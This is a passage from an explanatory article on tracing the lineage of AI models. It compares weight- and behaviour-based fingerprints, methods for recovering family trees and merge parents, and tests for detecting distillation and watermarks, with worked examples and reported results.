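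Help Net Security reports that all four errors involved drastic changes in architecture. In one case, a developer had distilled a 12-layer model into a 4-layer model half as wide. If the smaller model inherited none of the larger one's weights, the weights contained no link for the kit to detect. In another, a developer had rebuilt the vocabulary before further pretraining on specialised text. Cisco regards such cases as fundamental limits of comparing two models' weights.

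The initial architecture check is harder to justify, because treating identical specifications as proof of a relationship would wrongly classify Zhu and colleagues' two OLMo models as related. The kit did correctly classify OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 as unrelated, presumably because their configurations differ in some detail. A cautious user would check the weights even when the architectures match.

### False positives compared

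Zeng, Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running five methods on the same 60 derivatives and 90 unrelated pairs. The table gives the share of derivatives that each method found when its threshold allowed at most 1% false positives, which means none among 90 unrelated pairs. Intrinsic Fingerprint compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, while REEF compares the models' internal activity when they process the same text.

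| Method | Fine-tuned | Long further pretraining | Pruned | All 60 derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HuRef | 100% | 50% | 80% | 87% |
| Intrinsic Fingerprint | 100% | 30% | 40% | 75% |
| Cosine similarity of raw weights | 50% | 60% | 10% | 43% |
| REEF | 100% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

Each category contains only ten derivatives, and the team that ran the comparison also invented AWM. Although the test found no false positives in 90 pairs, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

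REEF did badly because it gave high scores to many unrelated models. Unrelated pairs averaged above 40%, and some scored more than 95%. Yet *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both REEF and HuRef identified the correct base model for all 48 derivatives in its test. The two results are compatible because, in that test, the true parent only had to score higher than the other candidates. If the true parent is not among the candidates, the highest score belongs to an unrelated model, and with REEF that score may still be high enough to suggest a relationship.

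Thresholds that work on one set of models can also fail on another. HuRef's highest score among the 90 unrelated pairs was 12%, but in Chen and colleagues' data it scored Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's first 7B model at 38%, even though they have separate origins. Intrinsic Fingerprint gave the same two models a correlation of 0.956. That would look like strong evidence in a public accusation of copying, but every real derivative in the study scored at least 0.997.

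Zhu and colleagues' original test is the only one of these methods whose false-positive rate doesn't depend on a benchmark. If its assumptions hold, a threshold of one in a million falsely links independent models once in a million comparisons. But the test works only on models with the same architecture, and it can miss a derivative if someone has reordered its units.

As with tests of behaviour, checking a model against more candidates makes a false match more likely. Cisco's kit can compare a model with a database of about 150 base models, and such a scan needs a stricter threshold than the clinic's comparison with one suspected parent.

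## Telling parent from child and assembling the whole tree

Most of the tests in the last two sections can show that the clinic's chatbot is related to another model, but not which one came from the other. They measure the distance between two models, which is the same in both directions.

The direction of descent matters most when a flaw first appears partway down a family. Suppose researchers find a flaw in M, a medical model closely related to the clinic's model. If the clinic's model descends from M, it may have inherited the flaw. If M descends from the clinic's model, M's developer may have introduced the flaw, and the clinic's model may never have had it. Ogawa and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can pass a weakness from parent to child but not from child to parent. If the flawed model is the family's base model, the engineer only needs to show that the clinic's model belongs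 to the family, because every member descends from the base.

If an investigator knows all the links in a tree and which model is the root, they can tell parent from child in every link, because descent always runs away from the root.

Upload dates are an easily obtained clue to which model is the parent. Horwitz and colleagues' proposal for an atlas of public models combines these dates with signs that a model is a duplicate or a quantised copy to predict links between models on Hugging Face. But a re-upload of an old model can have a later date than that model's own descendants, because the date records only when somebody posted the file.

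### MoTHer

MoTHer (Model Tree Heritage Recovery), by Horwitz and colleagues, builds a directed tree from weights alone. It uses the distance between models to place the links, a statistic called kurtosis to choose their directions, and a standard algorithm to join them into a tree.

The distance between two models is the straight-line distance between their weights in each layer, averaged over the layers. In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of links separating two models.

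For LoRA models, MoTHer uses a sharper measure of distance, the rank of the difference between two models' weights. A LoRA correction *BA* in which *B* has 16 columns has a rank of at most 16, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most 16 independent ones. Under this measure, two siblings can be farther from each other than either is from their parent. If their corrections have ranks 16 and 8, those are their distances from the parent, but the distance between them can be 24.

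Kurtosis measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values. For the weights *w* in one layer, with mean μ, it is:

*k* = average of (*w* − μ)⁴ / [average of (*w* − μ)²]²

MoTHer adds up the kurtosis of a model's layers. The weights −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1. The weights −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2 have the same variance, but their kurtosis is 4 because all of the variation comes from two of them.

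Horwitz and colleagues found that the kurtosis of a model's weights rises during pretraining and falls during fine-tuning. Among fine-tuned relatives, the model with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the older. The team suggests that kurtosis follows this pattern because a model needs more varied weights to represent a large general dataset than a small specialised one. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but only kurtosis changed consistently in one direction.

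Suppose that A is a base model, B is a fine-tuned version of A, and C is a fine-tuned version of B. A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 1 apart, and A and C are 1.4 apart. The distances favour the links A–B and B–C, but three directed trees have those links. MoTHer adds a penalty to any arrow that runs from lower to higher kurtosis. If the penalty is 0.3 and kurtosis falls from A to B to C, the costs are:

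| Tree | Distance | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B → A and B → C | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| C → B → A | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

Here, the tree with the lowest total edge weight is the true one. With more models, there are too many trees to list, so MoTHer uses the Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which gives each model the parent with the lowest edge weight and then breaks any loops while adding as little as possible to the total. One wrong comparison can still move the root. If B happened to have a higher kurtosis than A, the tree with the lowest total would start at B.

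The team tested MoTHer mainly on image classifiers it had fine-tuned itself. Each main group contained 105 models in five families, each with a base, four children and sixteen grandchildren. Given the number of families, MoTHer sorted the models into them without error. It then got both the position and direction right for 100% of links when the models used LoRA with varied ranks, 96% when all the ranks were the same, and 94% when the models were fully fine-tuned. In a group that mixed LoRA and full fine-tuning, it scored 90% on each tree. Random guessing would score about 5%.

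On a larger family of 121 models in five generations, accuracy was 79%. If errors were independent, all four links from the base to one of the youngest models would be correct about 39% of the time.

MoTHer also lost little accuracy when the team altered the weights. Removing 90% of them reduced accuracy from 89% to 85%, and quantising half the models reduced it by less than one percentage point.

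The kurtosis step requires the investigator to know whether each model came from general training or from specialised fine-tuning. When the team tested MoTHer on five versions of Stable Diffusion, a series of public image generators, they reversed the kurtosis rule because each version had received further general training. The usual rule would have favoured the wrong directions. With the rule reversed, MoTHer recovered all but one of the links, mistaking version 1.4 for a child of version 1.3 when it was a sibling.

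Many language models fall between the two kinds of training. Llemma, for example, descends from Llama 2 through hundreds of billions of tokens of further training, mostly on code and mathematics. It's unclear whether its kurtosis should have risen or fallen, and Horwitz and colleagues leave detecting the training stage from the weights to future work.

### Other signs of direction in the weights

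A simpler rule compares the overall size of the weights. Yu and Wang (2025) argue in *Neural Phylogeny* that training tends to increase a model's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so the parent should have the smaller norm. This identified the right parent for 95% to 97% of pairs of Stable Diffusion models and 89% of Llama 2 pairs, but only 58% of Llama 3 pairs, barely better than chance.

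The rule probably fails because the effect depends on how the developer trained the model. *Stemma*, the results page for a research prototype that traces lineage, compares two small base models with their instruction-following versions. The norm fell in all eight weight tables measured for Qwen2.5-0.5B but rose in all eight for SmolLM2-135M.

Yu and Wang also trained a neural network to recognise parents and children from examples. It got the direction right for 92% of Llama 2 pairs and 80% of Llama 3 pairs. But the data contained only two Llama base models, so the network may partly have learned to recognise those two.

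A third model from the same family, called the witness, can help tell parent from child when the pair alone doesn't provide enough information. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions from each model in the pair to the other model and to the witness. It chooses the model with the lower cosine between those two directions as the parent. If the weights were positions on a map, a parent might be at the centre, with its child A one kilometre east and another child, the witness W, one kilometre north. From the parent, A and W lie at right angles, so the cosine is 0. From A, the parent is due west and W is north-west, so the cosine is 0.71.

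Li and colleagues tested the rule on 176 language models in 16 families. With one witness, it identified the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs, better than either the norm rule or MoTHer's kurtosis rule on the same models. The method also found the base in 15 or all 16 families, depending on the version.

These families were simple. Each had one base model with many descendants, and Hugging Face's records supplied the links. The rule can fail in a deeper family. If W descends from A and is one kilometre north of it, A and W are 45 degrees apart as seen from the parent, but the parent and W are at right angles as seen from A, so the rule would wrongly choose A as the parent.

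Li and colleagues' formula gives the same result. Let ρ be the cosine between the two models as seen from the parent, and let λ be the child's distance from the parent divided by the witness's. The rule is right only if ρ is less than λ/2. In the deeper family, ρ is 0.71 and λ/2 is 0.35, so the rule fails. An investigator therefore needs to know something about the shape of the tree to choose a good witness. In a separate test, the team correctly ordered the models in five chains of repeated fine-tuning, but it had to specify the base of each chain.

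Some alterations leave marks that indicate which model is the parent and which is the child, even without outside evidence. Quantisation restricts weights to a small set of values, pruning sets some weights to zero, and extending a vocabulary adds rows to the embedding table. Nobody can restore the lost precision or the removed weights from the altered model alone, so a model with these marks is very likely to be the child.

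*Stemma* looks for such marks and gives no answer when the evidence is weak. It named the right parent in all three quantised pairs, both pruned pairs and both pairs with an extended vocabulary. It gave no answer for ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA or continued pretraining, with one example of each. Seven correct answers out of seven are statistically compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 65%, although there is a strong physical reason to expect success. The more serious limitation is that *Stemma* gave no answer for ordinary fine-tuning, where a developer is likely to add or remove a behavioural flaw.

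The prototype's developer also tried to learn the weight of each clue from 21 pairs. Accuracy on new pairs fell to 50%, and the learned rule treated quantised models as the parents of their originals, so the published version uses hand-set weights. *Stemma* can also estimate the parents of merged models, which the next section covers.

### TRACE

Ogawa and colleagues' method, TRACE, infers a directed tree with only grey-box access. It uses the traces that fine-tuning leaves in the probabilities a model and its descendants assign to the training examples.

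The investigator collects questions and answers for each task that developers might have used to fine-tune the models, such as translation or mathematics. For every model *m*, TRACE calculates *S*<sub>*m*</sub>, the average logarithm of the probability it gives to each token of an answer. The deviation from model *f* to model *m* on task τ is:

δ<sub>τ</sub>(*f* → *m*) = average over the examples of (*S*<sub>*m*</sub> − *S*<sub>*f*</sub>)

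A positive deviation means *m* fits the task better than *f* does. Swapping the two models reverses the sign, which lets TRACE infer direction.

Suppose a developer fine-tuned a base model, R, on mathematics to make G. Somebody fine-tuned G on translation to make C, and then C on summarising to make D. Another developer fine-tuned R on summarising to make H. The table gives invented but typical deviations from each possible parent to C, covering the four possible relations between two models.

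| Possible parent of C | True relation to C | Mathematics | Translation | Summarising | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Parent | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| R | Earlier ancestor | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | Descendant | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| H | Neither ancestor nor descendant | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Only the true parent should differ from C on exactly one task, with C fitting that task better. The score rewards this pattern:

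*s*(*f* → *m*) = largest deviation − max(second-largest deviation, size of the most negative deviation)

The main version of the method, TRACE-Edge, calculates this score for every ordered pair of models. It then uses the Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm to find the tree with the highest total score.

The score can go wrong if one task has a much larger effect than the others. If the mathematics deviation were 1.5 instead of 0.5, R would score 1.1 as the parent of C and beat G. This is a realistic concern because Ogawa and colleagues found far larger deviations for mathematics than for other tasks.

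Another version, TRACE-Set, depends less on the size of the deviations. It lists the tasks on which each model clearly improves on the base, then looks for a parent whose list is the same except for one missing task. C's list would contain mathematics and translation, and G's only mathematics. But someone has to choose how large an improvement must be to count, and the team did this using other trees whose structure it knew.

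The team built 25 trees to test the method, five from each of five designs. Four designs had seven models: a base, two children and four grandchildren. The fifth added two great-grandchildren. The bases were Llama models with three billion and eight billion weights and a Qwen model with three billion. In one design, every task was a form of summarising. The team trained all the derivatives with LoRA.

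The table gives the share of models for which each method named the right parent. Every method received the identity of the base.

| Method | Using the actual training examples | Using other examples of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Tree built from similarity of outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Naming the base as every model's parent | 31.7% | 31.7% |

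Choosing parents at random would be right 16.7% of the time in a seven-model tree and 12.5% in a nine-model tree.

TRACE does worse without the training examples because much of what it detects is a model's familiarity with those examples, not its skill at the task. The examples matter most for detecting older training. To tell whether C came from G or H, TRACE has to detect that C once trained on mathematics. The deviation for an ancestor's task was positive in 22 of 24 cases with the training examples, but in only 11 of 24 with other examples, about what chance would produce. The most recent task was easier to detect, with a positive deviation in 25 of 32 cases, but that task alone doesn't identify the parent.

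Ogawa and colleagues expect that people tracing inherited vulnerabilities won't have the training examples. Without them, TRACE-Edge beat the simpler output-based method by only about five percentage points, and its accuracy varied widely between trees. For trees based on the eight-billion-weight Llama model, it averaged 23%, worse than always naming the base. On the one tree the team built with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, both versions of TRACE were perfect with the training examples. Without them, the output-based method scored 87%, TRACE-Edge 50% and TRACE-Set 33%.

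If the base is unknown, TRACE can guess it by choosing the model whose fit varies least from task to task. This method found the right base for 22 of the 25 trees with the training examples and 15 without them. When TRACE had to guess the base, TRACE-Edge's accuracy at naming parents fell to 71.0% with the examples and 47.5% without them.

The problem was much easier with access to the weights. Connecting models by weight distance recovered every undirected link in every tree, and because the base was known, those links would also have determined every direction. TRACE is therefore most useful for models whose weights are unavailable. Public families may be harder to reconstruct than these trees, which the team made with uniform settings and no missing members.

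### Checking a claimed parent

Sometimes the question is whether one particular model is another's direct parent, as when a developer claims credit for somebody else's model. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, propose a test for such claims. They reason that whatever the parent knew must either survive in the child or be part of what fine-tuning changed. The test has three steps:

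1. Construct an artificial "evolution model" to represent what fine-tuning changed. Its weights are θ<sub>0</sub> + θ<sub>P</sub> − θ<sub>C</sub>, where θ<sub>P</sub> and θ<sub>C</sub> are the weights of the claimed parent and the child, and θ<sub>0</sub> are the weights from which the parent's own training began.
2. Give the same inputs to the parent, the child and the evolution model, and convert each model's responses into a list of numbers.
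3. Use a small neural network to combine the lists for the child and the evolution model. The score is the cosine similarity between the result and the parent's list.

The team trained this network on pairs of models with known relationships. In families of small image classifiers, scores clustered around 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. Shang and colleagues therefore take a score above 0.3 as evidence of descent and one above 0.7 as evidence of a direct parent.

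The test also worked well on language models from Hugging Face, finding 97% of true links in a Llama family and 99% in a Qwen family, with false-positive rates of 2% and 1%. When the task was to reject false claims of direct parenthood among Llama models, a true parent scored higher than a false one about 98% of the time. That figure is less certain than it looks because the team used siblings in place of grandparents.

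The test can also provide some evidence about distillation. Shang and colleagues distilled image classifiers into smaller models with a different design, then distilled those back into the original design so they could run the test. It still detected 76% of the most accurate students, but only 36% of the least accurate.

Besides the two sets of weights, the test requires the parent's starting weights, suitable inputs, and examples of known relationships for training the network. Shang and colleagues assume that a trusted authority, working with the platforms that host models, can obtain and verify this evidence. The clinic's engineer probably wouldn't have it. The test also assesses one claimed relationship at a time and does not assemble a tree.

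### What the methods take for granted

| Method | What it infers | What the investigator must already know | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoTHer | A whole tree | The number of families and each model's stage of training | Image-model families of 21 to 121 |
| Witness Overlap | The parent in a linked pair, or the base of a family | Which models belong to the family | 176 language models in 16 families |
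| *Stemma* | The parent in a linked pair | That the pair is linked | Ten pairs |
| TRACE | A whole tree | Every fine-tuning task and, for best results, the base | 25 trees of seven or nine models |
| Lineage attestation | Whether a claimed parent is genuine | The parent's starting weights and examples of known relationships | Image models and several language-model families |

The trees in these tests are tiny compared with Hugging Face, which hosts 3.2 million models. Checking every pair would take about five trillion comparisons, and Horwitz and colleagues did not test MoTHer on that scale. In practice, an investigator would first use model cards or a quick similarity test to find a likely family, and any model missed at that stage would be missing from the tree.

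MoTHer and TRACE also assume that each model has one parent and that the parent is among the models being examined. The second assumption often fails, because developers delete models and companies keep many others private. Suppose a base model, R, had a child, P, which has been deleted, but P's children, X and Y, are still available. If X and Y each changed less from P than P had changed from R, they are probably closer to each other than either is to R. A method that joins the nearest models would then attach one of them, say X, to R and the other to X, wrongly making Y a descendant of X. If X's developer had introduced a flaw into X, an investigator using that tree would wrongly expect Y to have inherited it.

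## Models with more than one source

Suppose the developer of the clinic's chatbot merged two models, A and B, that different developers had fine-tuned from the same base. It then trained the merged model on answers from another company's model. The chatbot has two parents and a teacher, but the methods in the last section would identify only one parent. A tree that links the chatbot only to A leaves out B and the teacher, and the chatbot could have acquired a flaw from either.

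### From trees to networks

A network of arrows can represent the ancestry of models with more than one source, like the networks textual critics draw for manuscripts with several sources. The arrows run from older models to newer ones, so following them never leads back to the same model. A label on each arrow can show whether the older model supplied weights or training text and, for a merge, how much that parent contributed.

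Biologists use networks for similar reasons. *Graphical Models Induced by Irreversible Event Accumulation on Trees* (2026) explains that when organisms exchange genetic material, two ancestral histories join and a single tree can't describe the result. It suggests giving different blocks of the data their own trees. This could also suit a merged model whose layers have different origins.

Merges can also contain other merges. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes how developers merge a fine-tuned model with its own base to limit the loss of earlier abilities, and sometimes merge the result with a third model. The base may be both a parent and a grandparent of the first merged model.

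Links through training data are far more common than links through weights, at least in well-documented models. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used AI agents to search the papers, model cards and code for four releases, then the documents for every model and dataset mentioned in them. They confirmed 1,654 links. Of these, 28 were through weights and 350 involved generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data, usually with another model. Most of the rest were links to datasets.

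Some of these chains had eight steps. The main paper for DR Tulu, a research model, says OpenAI models generated its training data, but some of the data came from a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The search covered only what developers had disclosed, so the true number of links is probably higher.

### Why distance misplaces a merge

Merging can make a model look older than its own parents. Imagine that models' weights are positions on a map. The base, R, is at the centre, A is 5 kilometres east of it, and B is 5 kilometres north. A merge, M, that is 60% A and 40% B lies 3 kilometres east and 2 kilometres north of R. The distances are:

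| | R | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.6 |
| **A** | 5 | 0 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| **B** | 5 | 7.1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| **M** | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0 |

The merged model M is closer to the base model R than either parent is because it keeps only 60% of A's changes and 40% of B's. If the two sets of changes are equally large and at right angles, M's distance from R is √(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.72, times each parent's distance from R.

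The shortest set of links that connects all four models is R–M, M–A and M–B. With R as the root, this tree makes M the parent of A and B, when they are actually M's parents. If A's developer had introduced a flaw, an investigator using this tree would wrongly conclude that M couldn't have inherited it.

An outgroup doesn't solve the problem. Suppose D is another child of R, 5 kilometres away in a third direction, such as straight up. D is 7.1 kilometres from both A and B but only 6.2 from M, so M again looks older than its parents.

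*Stemma* reports a real example in which the developer merged a fine-tuned model and a model with continued pretraining in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4. The merge's distance from the base was 0.00068, smaller than either parent's (0.00082 and 0.00161). This is only one merge, but the geometry suggests that the problem is common.

The witness method, which compares directions instead of distances, can at least distinguish a merge from the family's base. When Li and colleagues merged pairs of models from the same family, the method correctly identified the base as the older model in about 96% to 97% of tests with one witness, and in at least 97.5% with all available witnesses. It did not identify which models had been merged.

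### Recovering the parents of a merge

Similarity scores alone can't identify a merged model's parents. *AttnDiff* (2026) compared one merged model with its three parents and found that the cosine similarity of the weights was 0.999 for each. If those three models share a base, a model fine-tuned from only one of them could have much the same scores.

It is more informative to work out which mixture of candidates would reproduce the merged model. Bin Adil and Aamir do this by subtracting the shared base from every model:

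*y* − *x*<sub>0</sub> ≈ β<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>) + β<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>) + …

Here *y* is the merged model's weights, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the base's, and *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the candidates'. Their tool, modelDNA, finds the best-fitting shares β<sub>1</sub>, β<sub>2</sub> and so on, and any remainder is the base's share. In the map example, the only way to reach a point 3 kilometres east and 2 north is to combine 0.6 of A's change with 0.4 of B's, which leaves nothing for the base.

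Subtracting the base model's weights is essential for estimating each source's share. Models fine-tuned from the same base have nearly identical weights, so it is hard to distinguish them by fitting the raw weights. The changes that different developers made to the base are usually almost at right angles to each other, which makes their shares much easier to estimate.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on two merges whose developers had published the recipes. For NeuralPipe-7B, the proportions varied from layer to layer, in opposite patterns for the attention and feed-forward parts. The recovered proportions had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones for attention and 0.970 for feed-forward. Monarch-7B had three parents with published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, which the method estimated as 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

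modelDNA did not label Monarch-7B a merge, although it is one. It applies that label only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single candidate. For Monarch-7B the figure was 22%, partly because the merging method had randomly discarded some of each parent's changes. A model that is not a merge but is a sibling of one candidate can reach about 25%, so lowering the threshold enough to catch Monarch-7B would create false positives.

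The result also depends on the list of candidates, because the shares show how a model was mixed only if its real parents are on the list. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B alone, and the tool gave Monarch-7B a share of 100% when it was listed. When the list contained only earlier ancestors, the tool gave 44% to one of the grandparents. The tool also can't analyse merges that changed the number of layers.

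*Stemma* uses a similar approach, but its developer tested it on only four merges:

| Merging method | Merges | Share of real parents found | False parents | Average error in the proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.0004 |
| SLERP | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.027 |
| TIES | 2 | 58% | 0 | 0.126 |
| All | 4 | 79% | 0 | 0.070 |

TIES was the hardest because it discards some of the parents' changes when they conflict. Four merges are too few to show that false parents are rare. The documentation for the *Stemma direction model* warns against using the software for automated takedowns or purchasing decisions.

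### Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

Nvidia's Nemotron models have a mix of Qwen, Llama and Nvidia weights, so they can be used to test whether fingerprints reveal different sources. In August 2026, Chang, Shah and colleagues examined whether two fingerprints reflected these three documented groups.

Cisco's fingerprint combines the five weight signals in its Model Provenance Kit. VAIL's fingerprint measures behaviour. VAIL runs a fixed text through a model, approximates the model's response as a linear calculation, and summarises that calculation as a list of numbers. Cisco's catalogue contained 184 models, and VAIL's contained 1,159.

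For each Nemotron model, the team found its nearest neighbours, 15 in Cisco's catalogue and 100 in VAIL's. They counted how many were Qwen models and calculated:

enrichment = average Qwen share of the neighbours / Qwen share of the whole catalogue

An enrichment of 1 means that Qwen models are as common among the neighbours as in the catalogue. Qwen models made up 14.9% of VAIL's catalogue but 28.1% of the neighbours of Nemotron models built on Qwen, an enrichment of 1.89.

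The team also made the same calculation for other families. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Models examined | Neighbours counted | VAIL (behaviour) | Cisco (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Nemotron | Qwen | 1.46 (1.15–1.76) | 1.27 (0.99–1.56) |
| Nemotron built on Qwen | Qwen | 1.89 (1.53–2.24) | 1.74 (1.46–2.02) |
| Google | Qwen | 1.00 (0.88–1.14) | 0.81 (0.40–1.21) |
| Meta | Qwen | 0.15 (0.06–0.28) | 0.30 (0.00–0.60) |
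| Google | Meta | 0.40 (0.21–0.62) | 0.71 (0.10–1.41) |
| Meta | Google | 0.30 (0.21–0.40) | 0.20 (0.00–0.50) |
| Meta | Nvidia | 0.86 (0.76–0.96) | 0.66 (0.21–1.17) |

Both methods showed clear enrichment for the Nemotron models built on Qwen. For Nemotron as a whole, the evidence from weights was weaker, and the interval narrowly included 1. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the models were independent, but seven of the 27 Qwen-based models in VAIL's group belong to one series, OpenCodeReasoning.

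The results for the three Nemotron groups were:

| Source of the weights | VAIL: models | VAIL: average Qwen share (range) | VAIL: enrichment | Cisco: models | Cisco: average Qwen share (range) | Cisco: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 27 | 28.1% (0–54%) | 1.89 | 22 | 20.9% (7–33%) | 1.74 |
| Nvidia | 10 | 20.4% (1–38%) | 1.37 | 9 | 11.9% (7–33%) | 0.99 |
| Llama | 9 | 3.9% (0–18%) | 0.26 | 6 | 0.0% (0–0%) | 0.00 |

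The team had predicted this order, with Qwen first and Llama last. To test it, they shuffled the group labels 100,000 times. The reported p-values, 0.00002 for VAIL and 0.00001 for Cisco, imply that at most one shuffle fit the predicted order as well as the real labels did.

These averages are a poor guide to any single model. One Nemotron model built on Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours by behaviour, while one built on Nvidia's own weights had 38. Enrichment also doesn't measure how much a model inherited. Even the Qwen-based models averaged only about three Qwen models among their 15 neighbours by weights, perhaps because many of the others were Nemotron models also derived from Qwen.

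### The puzzle of Nvidia's own models

The two methods gave different results for the models built on Nvidia's own weights. Qwen models appeared among their neighbours about as often as in the catalogue when the comparison used weights, but 37% more often when it used behaviour.

Chang, Shah and colleagues raise the possibility that these models learned from Qwen's outputs without inheriting its weights, but they can't distinguish this explanation from differences between the catalogues, differences between the fingerprints, or chance.

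There is independent evidence that Qwen influenced at least one of the models. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Nvidia trained versions of Nemotron 3 Nano on a mathematics dataset that Qwen models had helped generate. Nvidia also built a reward model on Qwen3 to score answers while training the larger Nemotron 3 Super. But Nemotron 3 Super is in neither group, and one documented case doesn't show that Qwen data caused the whole group's result.

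Nemotron 3 Nano is also the only difference between the two groups, as it is in VAIL's but not Cisco's. It can't explain the gap by itself, because even if it were the model with 38 Qwen neighbours, the other nine would still average about 18%, above the 14.9% expected from the catalogue.

Chance is harder to rule out, because VAIL's group has only ten models, their results vary widely, and the study gives no confidence interval for them. An enrichment of 1 is also an imperfect baseline, because in the same catalogue Google's models scored 1.00 for Qwen neighbours and Meta's scored 0.15.

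The weight result also varies between models, though its average looks neutral. The median Nvidia-based model had one Qwen neighbour out of 15, fewer than the 1.8 expected from the catalogue, but at least one had five. It would be more informative to run a controlled experiment that trains copies of one Nvidia model with and without Qwen-generated text, then checks whether only the behavioural fingerprint becomes more like Qwen's.

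### Detecting distillation

Companies often base accusations of distillation on records of how customers used their services. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA in the US issued an advisory about similar campaigns. The advisory named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

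Usage records can show that somebody collected a model's answers, but not which model they then trained on those answers, and outsiders usually can't check the records. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of the original model (the teacher) in the model trained on its answers (the student).

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that shared sequences of words were an unreliable guide to a student model's teacher. Grammatical patterns, such as the order of nouns and verbs, were more informative.

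Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, instead compare the student with an earlier version of itself, called the reference. For each candidate teacher, they calculate:

score = *L*<sub>reference</sub> − *L*<sub>student</sub>

*L* is the average loss on the teacher's answers, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Suppose the loss on teacher X's answers is 1.1 for the reference and 0.8 for the student, while the loss on teacher Y's answers is 0.6 for the reference and 0.5 for the student. The student has a lower loss on Y's answers, but it improves on the reference by more on X's answers (0.3 compared with 0.1), so X is more likely to be the teacher.

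The method identified the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that the team trained. It also picked DeepSeek's R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. A few dozen training examples were enough to leave a detectable trace. However, the method needs the teacher's full reasoning. When the team used only R1's final answers, the method never identified R1 as the teacher.

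Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder. The team set a threshold and tested it on the 19 students, both with and without the true teacher among the candidates. When the threshold was based on other students of the same teachers, 83% of decisions were correct, and the full test gave no false positives in the 19 cases without the true teacher. When the threshold was set without any of that teacher's students, accuracy fell to 61% and there were five false positives. The test also missed six of the seven students taught by a Llama model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

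Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to models with undisclosed teachers. R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, while OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ ranked near the top for R1. The team treats these results as preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another. One author works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the R1 result. The team considers its result for OpenAI's own GPT-OSS models highly uncertain because there was no suitable earlier version.

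Another approach is to compare a suspect model with students trained for the purpose. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained some models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on correct answers, then checked which group the suspect resembled. The test identified every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but they tried it with only one teacher and one type of student. For image models, *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or training data.

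A teacher's owner can make detection easier by watermarking its text. The owner uses a secret key to influence the model's choice of words in a way that readers can't notice. A student trained on the text may reproduce some of the pattern. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test for this at Meta:

1. Collect the suspect's answers, along with text from the teacher watermarked with the real key and with 999 decoy keys.
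2. For each collection, calculate how a small, separate model's weights would have to change to make that text more probable.
3. Remove the kinds of change that text from unwatermarked models also produces.
4. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's. If the suspect never learned from the watermarked text, the real key has only a one in 1,000 chance of coming first.

The team tested the method on 1,200 distilled students with 24 designs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of them, compared with 29% for the best earlier method. When the watermark depended on a longer stretch of preceding text, the new method detected 45% and the earlier one 1%. Most of the students the new method missed had failed to learn the task.

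The investigator has to test the subject that the student learned from the teacher. All the students here had learned mathematics. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method detected every student when it used similar mathematics questions, but only 5% of them with programming questions and 1% with ordinary chat. Further fine-tuning on other text also weakened the signal.

Detection is even harder when a student has several teachers. Rawat and colleagues' method assumes a single teacher. With watermarks, each teacher's owner could test for its own key, but the student may have trained on too little text from any one teacher for the test to work. Detection was no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text had the watermark, and exceeded 90% only when about three-quarters did. Xu, Robey and colleagues try to strengthen the signal in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) by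 choosing words especially likely to leave a detectable trace in a student.

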